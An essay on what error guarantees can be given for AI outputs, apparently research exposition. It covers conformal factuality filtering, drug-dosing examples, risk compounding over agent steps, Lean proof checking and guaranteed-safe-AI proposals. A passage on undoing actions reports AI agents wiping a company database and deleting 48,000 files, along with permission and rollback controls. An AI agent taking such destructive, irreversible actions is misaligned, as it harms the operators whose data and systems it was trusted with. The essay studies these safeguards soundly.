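All of this assumes that somebody can tell at once whether a checked answer is right. If experts take two days to review each sampled answer, the busy service gives two million more answers before the first bad result enters the test. At a 5% error rate, 100,000 of those would be wrong. An AI judge would be faster, but it may share the model's errors, and an update that makes both wrong in the same way would leave the score near zero.

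User complaints cost less to collect than a labelled sample and cover every answer. If users reliably reported a fifth of all errors, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 5% would appear as a rise in complaints from 0.2% to 1% of answers. The same calculation then gives a delay of about 1,130 answers, against 22,300 with the sample. But reporting may not be that reliable, because people complain about errors they notice, and a plausible but wrong dose may never produce a complaint. The operator therefore still needs to label a random sample, chosen before anyone has seen the answers. Otherwise, the hard cases may be the ones that go unlabelled.

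Dubey and Huo designed a monitor that allows for some missing labels. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system misses more often than it should:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(Mₜ − b))

Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b is the permitted miss rate, and λ is the size of the bet. With b = 10% and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true miss rate is 10%, these average out to 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however long the service runs, and this limits the chance of a false alarm if the alarm is set there. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually give a false alarm. If the operator decides beforehand not to label a question, the bet on it is zero and the money stays the same.

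In replays of stored test results, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases with a harmful change and in none of the 222 cases without one. But it tests the miss rate against a certified limit, which can be well above the target. In the model-swap experiment, with a target of 10% and 100 calibration questions, the limit was 17.5%. The old threshold's average miss rate of 16.4% was above the target but below the limit, so it would not warrant an alarm. A tighter limit requires more labelled questions.

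Xie suggests that an alarm should suspend the old guarantee until the operator has rebuilt it under the new conditions, with human review or another fallback in the meantime. Rebuilding it requires fresh calibration cases, and the service has no error bound until the correct answers to those cases are known.

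## What can be guaranteed about the claims in a piece of text?

A biography or a medical answer can contain dozens of claims, and one false claim may be enough to mislead the reader. If each of twenty claims has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is only

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If each response makes twenty claims and 99% of all claims are right, the share of responses without errors depends on how the errors cluster. It would be 80% if no response had more than one error, and 99% if every response with an error had all twenty claims wrong. If errors are independent, each claim must be right about 99.95% of the time for a whole response to be right 99% of the time.

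*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer comparing two drugs, amitriptyline and alprazolam. Nineteen of its 21 claims are right. The other two wrongly deny that amitriptyline is used for anxiety disorders and that confusion is a typical side effect. A system that can only refuse whole answers would have to withhold all 21 claims. Conformal factuality instead deletes individual claims, and guarantees that all the remaining claims are supported in a chosen proportion of answers.

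### From a checked set of responses to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed the method. It has five steps:

1. A program, usually another language model, splits the response into separate claims.
2. The system scores each claim, for example by how many repeated answers to the same question contain it.
3. The developer takes a calibration set of responses whose claims someone has already checked. For each response, the developer records the highest score of any unsupported claim, or zero if there are none.
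4. The developer computes the threshold from these numbers as in ordinary conformal prediction.
5. In a new response, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, then merges the rest into readable text.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 biographies. For a 90% target the threshold is the 90th smallest number, say 0.78, and for a 95% target it is the 95th, say 0.94. The model then writes a biography of Marie Curie that makes five claims (the scores are invented):

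| Claim | Score | True? | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.96 | yes | kept | kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.93 | yes | kept | deleted |
| She died in 1934 | 0.81 | yes | kept | deleted |
| She took her first degree in Vienna | 0.62 | no | deleted | deleted |
| She named polonium after Poland | 0.55 | yes | deleted | deleted |

The 90% target leaves the claims that Curie was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1934. It removes the false claim, along with a true one that scored even lower. The 95% target leaves only the claim about her birthplace.

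The guarantee follows from the earlier ranking argument. The highest-scoring false claim in a new biography has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold, in which case the system deletes it and every other false claim. The 10% failure rate applies to whole biographies, so one in ten may still contain a false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto describe deletion as making an answer less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born anywhere in the state, whereas an answer that names the farm is true only if he was born on that farm. A vaguer answer is therefore somewhat like a larger protection level, and an empty answer is like an infinite one.

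### The first experiments

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

At first, 25% to 30% of the biographies were fully supported. Deleting about half the claims raised this share to 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised it from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised it from 75% to about 90%.

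Each trial used only 25 responses for calibration and 25 for testing, so the results varied between trials, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### Keeping more of the text

Later studies have mostly tried to delete fewer true claims while meeting the same target. In the original method, a single false claim with a high score determines the number recorded for a whole calibration response, so a few such claims can raise the threshold for every response.

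Noh and colleagues use more of the scores. Three language models each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the system averages their estimates, giving some models more weight than others. It then ranks the claims from most to least probable and, as in the twenty-claim calculation, multiplies their probabilities together, keeping claims until the product drops below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. The guarantee holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, because calibration sets the threshold, but with better estimates the filter keeps more of the text.

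They compared this with the original method and with a 2024 method by Cherian and others, which adjusts the threshold to the response. The figures are the share of claims kept:

| Text and method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, original method | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical answers, Cherian and others | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Medical answers, Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |
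| Biographies, original method | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Biographies, Cherian and others | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| Biographies, Noh and colleagues | 43% | 25% | 13% |

At the same 80% target, the original method kept about half the claims in its authors' test on biographies and 2% here. The two studies used different responses and labels, so retention on one dataset is a poor guide to retention on another.

Cherian and others' method can also keep more text by allowing a higher error rate for some responses. When Noh and colleagues tried this on biographies, it kept 26% of claims, but only 72% of the responses were fully supported. Noh and colleagues' own method kept 28% of claims, with 90% of responses fully supported. The equivalent in navigation would be accepting a higher integrity risk whenever the protection level became inconveniently large.

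Rubashevskii and colleagues' adaptive threshold makes the guarantee hold more evenly across topics. With an 80% target and text from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the share of fully supported texts ranged from 65% to 88% across eight topics with a shared threshold, and from 78% to 81% with the adaptive one. However, both thresholds deleted more than 80% of the correct claims.

A larger model doesn't necessarily give better scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that a small program trained to tell whether one text supports another did at least as well as language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation. As with other changes of model, a threshold set with GPT-4's claims could miss its target on a smaller model's text, especially in mathematics.

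A method can also keep more text by offering a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with claims about images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those kept. With a 10% limit, every response could contain nine supported claims and one unsupported claim, so that no response would be fully supported. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a related guarantee that required only a chosen share of each response's claims to be supported, and found that it gained little.

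### When one step depends on another

Deleting a claim from a biography usually leaves the others intact, but a step in a calculation may make no sense without the one before it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show this with a problem about a straight line through the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q). The task is to find p + q. The model's solution begins:

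1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. So p = 8.

The original method deleted step 2 and kept step 3. Every remaining equation was true, but the reader could no longer see where −9/(p − 2) came from.

To prevent this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps each step relies on. Their system keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on, and they calibrate the threshold on these connected sets. On competition mathematics, the system kept close to 80% of the steps with a 90% target.

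The result may still not answer the question. Later in the same solution, the model failed to subtract 5 when solving for q. Deleting that error and the wrong total it produced leaves a sound derivation of p but no value for p + q. In the test with a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer.

One remedy is to give the filtered solution back to the model and ask it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, this cut the model's error rate from 28% to 10%. When the filter ignored the links between steps, the rate fell only to 26%. But the completed solution is new text, so the guarantee for the filtered version doesn't cover it.

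GPT-4o struggled to draw the graphs for long solutions, and the ones it drew for biographies were nonsensical, with claims that depended on each other in circles.

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) train the score itself. During training, they replace each yes-or-no decision in the filter with a smooth approximation so they can adjust the score directly to keep more correct steps. They then use the trained score in the ordinary filter, which preserves the guarantee.

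GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 mathematics problems averaged 7.3 steps. With a 90% target, filtering with the trained score kept an average of 6.0 steps, compared with 3.3 for the older score. With a 95% target, it kept 2.3, compared with 1.4. At targets of 98% and above, the filter deleted every step because few of the calibration solutions contained errors and the threshold became unstable.

In one example, a solution had twelve correct steps based on Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its roots. The model rarely chose that technique when asked again, so key steps scored zero under the older method and the old filter deleted all twelve. The trained score also reflected how the steps fitted together, and the filter using it kept nine. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that this approach may work less well on reasoning that is well organised but wrong.

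### True, but empty or misleading

An empty response counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how much this matters. Their system searches for documents in up to three rounds, using each round's results to write the next query, and then answers from what it found. They tested two small models on three sets of questions.

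With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of responses were fully supported, compared with 56% to 76% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the responses empty.

The user sees only the responses that still contain text. Suppose 96% of all responses count as fully supported and 90% are empty. The 4% that fail are then all among the 10% with text, so 4 in every 10 responses the user sees contain an unsupported claim. The same gap between joint and selective error arises when a system refuses whole questions.

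The small calibration set explains part of the heavy deletion. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 30 recorded numbers, so one bad response sets it for all the others.

A response can also be true and still mislead. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. Filtering removed everything except a short biography of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A user who wanted the American football player of that name would read about the wrong man, with no hint that there were others. In the drug comparison, a filter could keep the true claim that alprazolam reduces anxiety and delete the warning that it can cause dependence.

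*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes checking whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, which the guarantee does not cover. A stricter version of this measure, also outside the guarantee, counts only responses that contained enough correct information before filtering, to separate failures caused by the filter from those caused by the model.

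### Who decides what is supported?

"Supported" means that a chosen reference backs the claim. The reference might be one document, Wikipedia or anything a search engine can find, and a claim that agrees with an outdated page counts as supported. The result also depends on the labelling rules. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims, so an opinion about somebody's talent would count as supported. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that correctness in their tests means agreement with the annotator's view of what is true.

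The split into claims also affects what the figures mean. "Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" could be one claim or two, which changes the share of claims kept. Splitting can also remove a qualification, as when "he denied taking the money" becomes a claim that he took it. Merging the claims back together can add a false one. A program that joins "she moved to Paris in 1891" and "she married in 1895" might write that Curie moved there to marry, which is false. The guarantee assumes that merging adds nothing, and Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the separate claims so that they can check this.

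Most of the later studies rely at least partly on a language model to label the claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 40 claims. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.898. Most disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had rejected, an error that makes the filter delete too much but doesn't make it unsafe. Accepting false claims is more dangerous, and 40 claims are too few to show how often GPT-4o does that.

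A common misconception can get a high score, and the judge can also label it as true during calibration. If 5% of biographies contain one, the developer could measure a failure rate of 10% when the real rate is 15%. Rehman and Yeh's design is vulnerable to this problem because the same model writes the answer, splits it into claims and labels them.

One correction is prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated labels with a smaller number of human ones. According to Rehman and Yeh, a 2024 system called ARES uses it to evaluate answers based on retrieved documents. In its simplest form, the estimate is

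corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the responses that people also checked)

Suppose a judge finds faults in 4% of 10,000 responses. Experts check a random 500 of them and find faults in 7%, while the judge found faults in 4.2% of the same 500. Adding the difference of 2.8 percentage points to the original 4% gives a corrected rate of 6.8%. This estimate is uncertain because the difference was measured on only 500 responses. The correction also applies only to the average, so the developer still doesn't know which calibration labels are wrong or where the threshold should be.

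A developer could instead leave room for the judge's mistakes in the error budget:

P(a false claim remains) ≤ P(the judge finds one) + P(one remains and the judge misses it)

Suppose the developer uses the judge's labels to calibrate the filter to a failure rate of 2%. Experts then read 100 filtered responses that the judge passed and find nothing false. By the rule of three, the second term is at most 3% with 95% confidence, so the total is at most 5%. Most of that 5% is the allowance for the judge's errors, and reducing it requires paying experts to read more responses.

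### Failures per response and per approach

Hittesdorf and colleagues achieved the lowest error rate among these results in their second test, on 710 problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their filter met a 99% target and kept 18% of the claims.

| System | Failures allowed | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided precision approach | 1 in 5,000,000 approaches | Service at least 99% of the time |
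| Hittesdorf and colleagues, mixed problems | 1 in 100 responses | 18% of claims |
| Noh and colleagues, medical answers | 1 in 20 responses | 30% of claims |
| Rehman and Yeh, multi-step search | 1 in 20 responses | 4% to 31% of claims |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | 1 in 5 responses | About half of claims |

Even the 1% rate is 50,000 times the navigation figure. Someone who reads twenty responses a day would see a false claim about once a day at a 5% failure rate, once every five days at 1%, and once in nearly 700 years at the navigation rate of one in five million.

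Most of these tests used small or old models, and stronger models should need less deletion. If well under 5% of a model's responses contain anything unsupported, the filter can meet a 95% target without deleting anything. But to meet a target of one failure in five million, the developer would need about five million checked responses to get any finite threshold. At twenty claims per response, that is 100 million claims, which would take one person more than 800 years to check at one claim a minute for 2,000 hours a year. An automated judge could finish far sooner, but someone would first have to show that it passes a false response less than once in five million.

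## Where does the comparison break for open-ended outputs?

Claim filtering works on statements that a reference either supports or doesn't. People also ask AI systems for advice, plans and actions, and many different responses to these requests can be right.

### One medical reply

Suppose a woman with heart failure and weak kidneys takes five medicines, including spironolactone. Her doctor adds the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim, and she asks a chatbot how to take it. The reply gives a dose, lists the interactions with her other medicines, and ends with general advice to rest, drink plenty of fluids and see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days.

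The navigation checklist has five parts. For this reply they might look like this:

| | Dose | Interaction list | General advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Ratio to the right dose | Interactions missing or wrongly included | No agreed scale |
| Limit | A largest safe ratio for this drug and patient | For example, no serious interaction missing | None |
| Bound on this output | Calibration cases or a dose calculator | A lookup of every pair of drugs | None |
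| Unit of risk | One recommended dose | One list, or one pair of drugs | Unclear |
| Time to alert | Before the first tablet | Before the first tablet | Unclear, as harm may build up over days |

The dose behaves most like a position. If the right dose is 400 milligrams and the reply gives 800, it is wrong by a factor of two, and a pharmacist could decide how large a factor is tolerable, though that limit would differ between patients. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* points out that children's doses depend on weight, age and maturity, and that the safe range can be narrow and change quickly. A developer could bound the error with conformal prediction, using doses that pharmacists had checked. Some check of this kind seems necessary, because *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment as inaccurate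 and inconsistent.

The developer can count omissions from the list. The woman's six medicines make 15 pairs, and a hospital patient on 15 medicines has 105. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* found that models identified an interaction only 68% to 80% of the time when the patient took four to six medicines. They missed 24% to 30% of the combinations that patients should avoid altogether. One interaction they missed was between the woman's antibiotic and spironolactone, which together can raise potassium to a dangerous level.

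Newer models do better on some omissions. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested whether four models would detect that a synthetic patient with kidney disease lacked a recommended drug. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast detected every omission for two classes of drug, but there were so few cases that the true rate could be as low as 90%. For a third class, the four models' scores ranged from 46% to 91%.

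Counting omissions also requires a complete list to compare against, and the reference works disagree. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* looked up 120 risky pairs of herbs and drugs in four databases. Only 2 appeared in all four, and 104 appeared in just one. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* found that three databases differed on how severe interactions were and how to manage them. A developer can pick one database and define the error bound relative to it, much as Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, used UpToDate's interaction checker as their standard. The bound then covers disagreement with UpToDate, which is narrower than harm to the patient.

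The general advice has nothing comparable. One good doctor might say three days and another two. A panel could mark the advice out of ten, but the woman couldn't tell from a bound of "within two marks" what might happen to her. Drinking plenty of fluids is sensible for most people with a fever, but it could be dangerous for her if her heart specialist has told her to limit them.

### Why the navigation method runs out

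A position error is the distance to one true point. If several answers are acceptable, the error has to be the distance to the nearest of them:

error(y) = min d(y, a), over all acceptable answers a

For a dose, the acceptable answers might range from 380 to 420 milligrams, and d is a difference in milligrams. But nobody can list all the acceptable ways to advise a patient with a fever, and two equally good replies may have no sentence in common.

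The alert limit is just as hard to set in advance. ICAO could derive its 35-metre limit from obstacle clearance because every aircraft on an approach faces the same terrain, and the receiver is set for the operation it is supporting. A chatbot's developer often can't find out who is asking or why.

RAIM can turn a mismatch among satellite distance measurements into an error bound in metres because geometry links each distance to the receiver's position. No equation links a mistake about fluids to a second answer about potassium, so nobody can use disagreement among replies to calculate the largest possible harm. The dose is a partial exception because dosing rules link it to weight and kidney function.

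An SBAS can check its errors every second against antennas at surveyed positions. A pharmacist might take ten minutes to review the woman's reply, and a blood test might not reveal the potassium problem until days later. Databases can supply answers sooner for well-known drugs. But *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that models did well on common interactions and failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. Rare interactions and new guidelines also have few past cases with known answers, so calibration would help least where the models failed.

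Finally, open-ended outputs have no natural unit of exposure. Aviation uses hours or approaches. A chatbot's developer could count claims, replies, conversations or patients, and the choice greatly changes the error rate. If one claim in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, about 2% of replies with 20 claims contain an error, but about 18% of people who read ten such replies encounter at least one. The developer may also be unable to count tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to group the requests it receives from customers' software into sessions.

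### Risk over many steps

The unit matters even more for AI agents, which use tools to act on files, accounts and websites and may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a hundred steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task a model can finish with a given probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

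H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance with about 690 steps. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make long tasks possible quite suddenly, but aviation's figures are still hard to reach, because keeping the risk of failure in a hundred-step task within 10⁻⁷ would require a risk of about 10⁻⁹ per step.

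The formula assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that the model never repairs a mistake. As with the claims in a response, the result depends on how errors cluster. With a 1% error rate at every step, anywhere from 1% to 100% of hundred-step runs could contain an error.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total as words came in. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but Qwen3-32B, the best of them when answering directly, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more new mistakes. This didn't happen with models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one go. Earlier errors can make a bad run worse, but they don't affect the chance of the first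 error, which is what determines a bound on error-free runs. *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy as falling rapidly over long sequences of simple steps.

There is a striking counterexample. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had small models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. A fresh call to the model handled each move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

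1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 votes, so the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is only about one in three. With k = 4, the wrong move wins once in 96 million votes, and that chance rises to about 99%.

Voting works here because someone defined the steps beforehand, every move has one right answer that the system can compare exactly, and that answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model makes the same mistake every time it is given a certain position, extra votes only confirm the mistake. Two pieces of medical advice would rarely match exactly, so the system would rarely have matching answers to count.

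### What can an agent undo before the alert?

A warning about an action is useful if it arrives before the action or while somebody can still reverse the damage, but agents can act very fast. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that destroyed the data in 9 seconds, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, the second agent would have deleted about 2,800 files in the six seconds aviation allows for a warning.

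In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo. They say exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message after a customer has read it fails the last condition, however good the backups are.

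In the tests, restoring a whole file from even a good backup erased work that a colleague had added since. Merging the two versions preserved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 were rated in the class that is hardest to undo, though these ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings with AI help, including some for tools that only read data, and agreed with about half. When he disagreed, he usually preferred a stricter class. Agents seem to use such tools sparingly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, though Claude classified the calls and could not see everything that Anthropic's customers' systems did. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with a hundred calls would still have a 55% chance of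 including at least one irreversible call.

An operator can make an agent ask permission before any action that it can't fully reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule like this to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs 1,904 times, about 1.6 times each. It would also have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action, but this result depends on counting a web page visit as a possible data leak.

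Another option is to delay the action. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds outside effects, such as an email, until checks on the whole transaction have passed. If a check fails, the system discards the email and rolls back its own changes. The alert then comes before the harm, but the delay slows the agent. This approach doesn't help with an effect that has already left the system, or with a task that needs a reply to the email before it can continue. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly notes that an agent can always roll back its own context, but only part of what it has done to the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

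### Outputs with an exact checker

Most long, open-ended outputs don't seem able to carry strong guarantees, but mathematical proofs are the big exception. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every logical step. A theorem may have endless proofs, and finding one can take great creativity, but the kernel only has to check whether the proof it is given is valid.

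On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI wrote the proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) lists several other large proofs that year, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

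That confidence comes from the checker, which examines every step of the actual output and so needs no calibration set, fault rate or assumption that this proof resembles earlier ones. No error rate for the writer could justify it. An author who left one mistake per million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without any. WAAS also relies on a monitor simpler than the filter it checks, but Lean's kernel can do more because it decides exactly whether a proof is valid.

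The checker can have bugs too. Breitner describes a spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and similar programs. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The communities checked the Riemann proof with both con-leche and another verified checker, as well as the official kernel and several programs by other people in different languages. They used an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not run.

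### Does the statement say what somebody meant?

A valid proof establishes exactly the statement that somebody typed, which may differ from the one they had in mind. MIT (2026) lecture notes call this specification risk and leave it to the human. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short example. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

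for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it, whereas a false statement has none. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily assume so. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis.

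For the real Riemann hypothesis, this gap is small. Experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Other statements are much longer. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

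Tests are useful for checking software, but a proof can establish more. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program. The new version passed zlib's test suite, but the suite could miss faults in cases it didn't contain. The AI then proved the new program correct for every possible input.

"Correct" again means meeting the specification. A natural specification for a compressor is that decompressing its output gives back the original data. A program that leaves the data unchanged meets this specification but saves no space. A single test comparing file sizes would expose the problem. A few concrete tests are therefore still useful after a proof, because they can reveal that the developer proved the wrong property.

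### Can anyone specify safety?

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from programs to AI systems acting in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is similar to integrity risk. ARIA, a British research agency, began funding this approach, aiming to give AI the sort of safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

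Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the advance in biology this would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

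Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) raise a more theoretical objection in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and show that under their definitions no system can be safe, trusted and always at least as capable as people. This result matters less for an integrity promise, which allows false outputs at a stated rate.

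Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer the demand for a complete model by saying that a model can leave out detail as long as it errs on the side of caution. WAAS works this way, since its designers never predicted the ionosphere exactly and only had to bound its effect on the signal. But that effect is a single well-studied quantity, measured in metres. A cautious model of the woman's body would have to allow for so many possible reactions that it might reject every dose, including the right one, in which case the guarantee would hold but the system would never be available. Whether useful bounds are possible therefore depends on the domain, and I think the critics are right about patients and the proponents about a good deal of software.

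ARIA's own programme has moved in that direction. Its original plan was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other AIs' actions against a world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training models to tools for formal verification. It now concentrates on secure software and on physical systems with clear rules, such as power grids. The software work has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified components withstood sustained attacks by test teams, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann also accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

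### Bounding part of an output

A more modest option is to guarantee only the fields or actions that have a usable measure of error. For the woman's reply, the system would put the dose in a separate field and display it only if it was within a set factor of a calculator's result. Ordinary software would look up every pair of her medicines in a named database. If the system could also order the prescription, it would hold the order until a pharmacist approved it. The advice would carry no bound, and the screen would have to make that clear.

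This could prevent a lot of harm with methods that already exist. But the parts of a reply affect each other. The dose field could be right while the advice below it tells her to take a second tablet if she feels no better by evening. To keep the bound meaningful, the system would have to stop the free text from changing the dose, and checking that is another open-ended problem. The calculator also depends on the weight and kidney results she enters. If she entered her weight in pounds where the form expected kilograms, the dose would pass the check and still be wrong.
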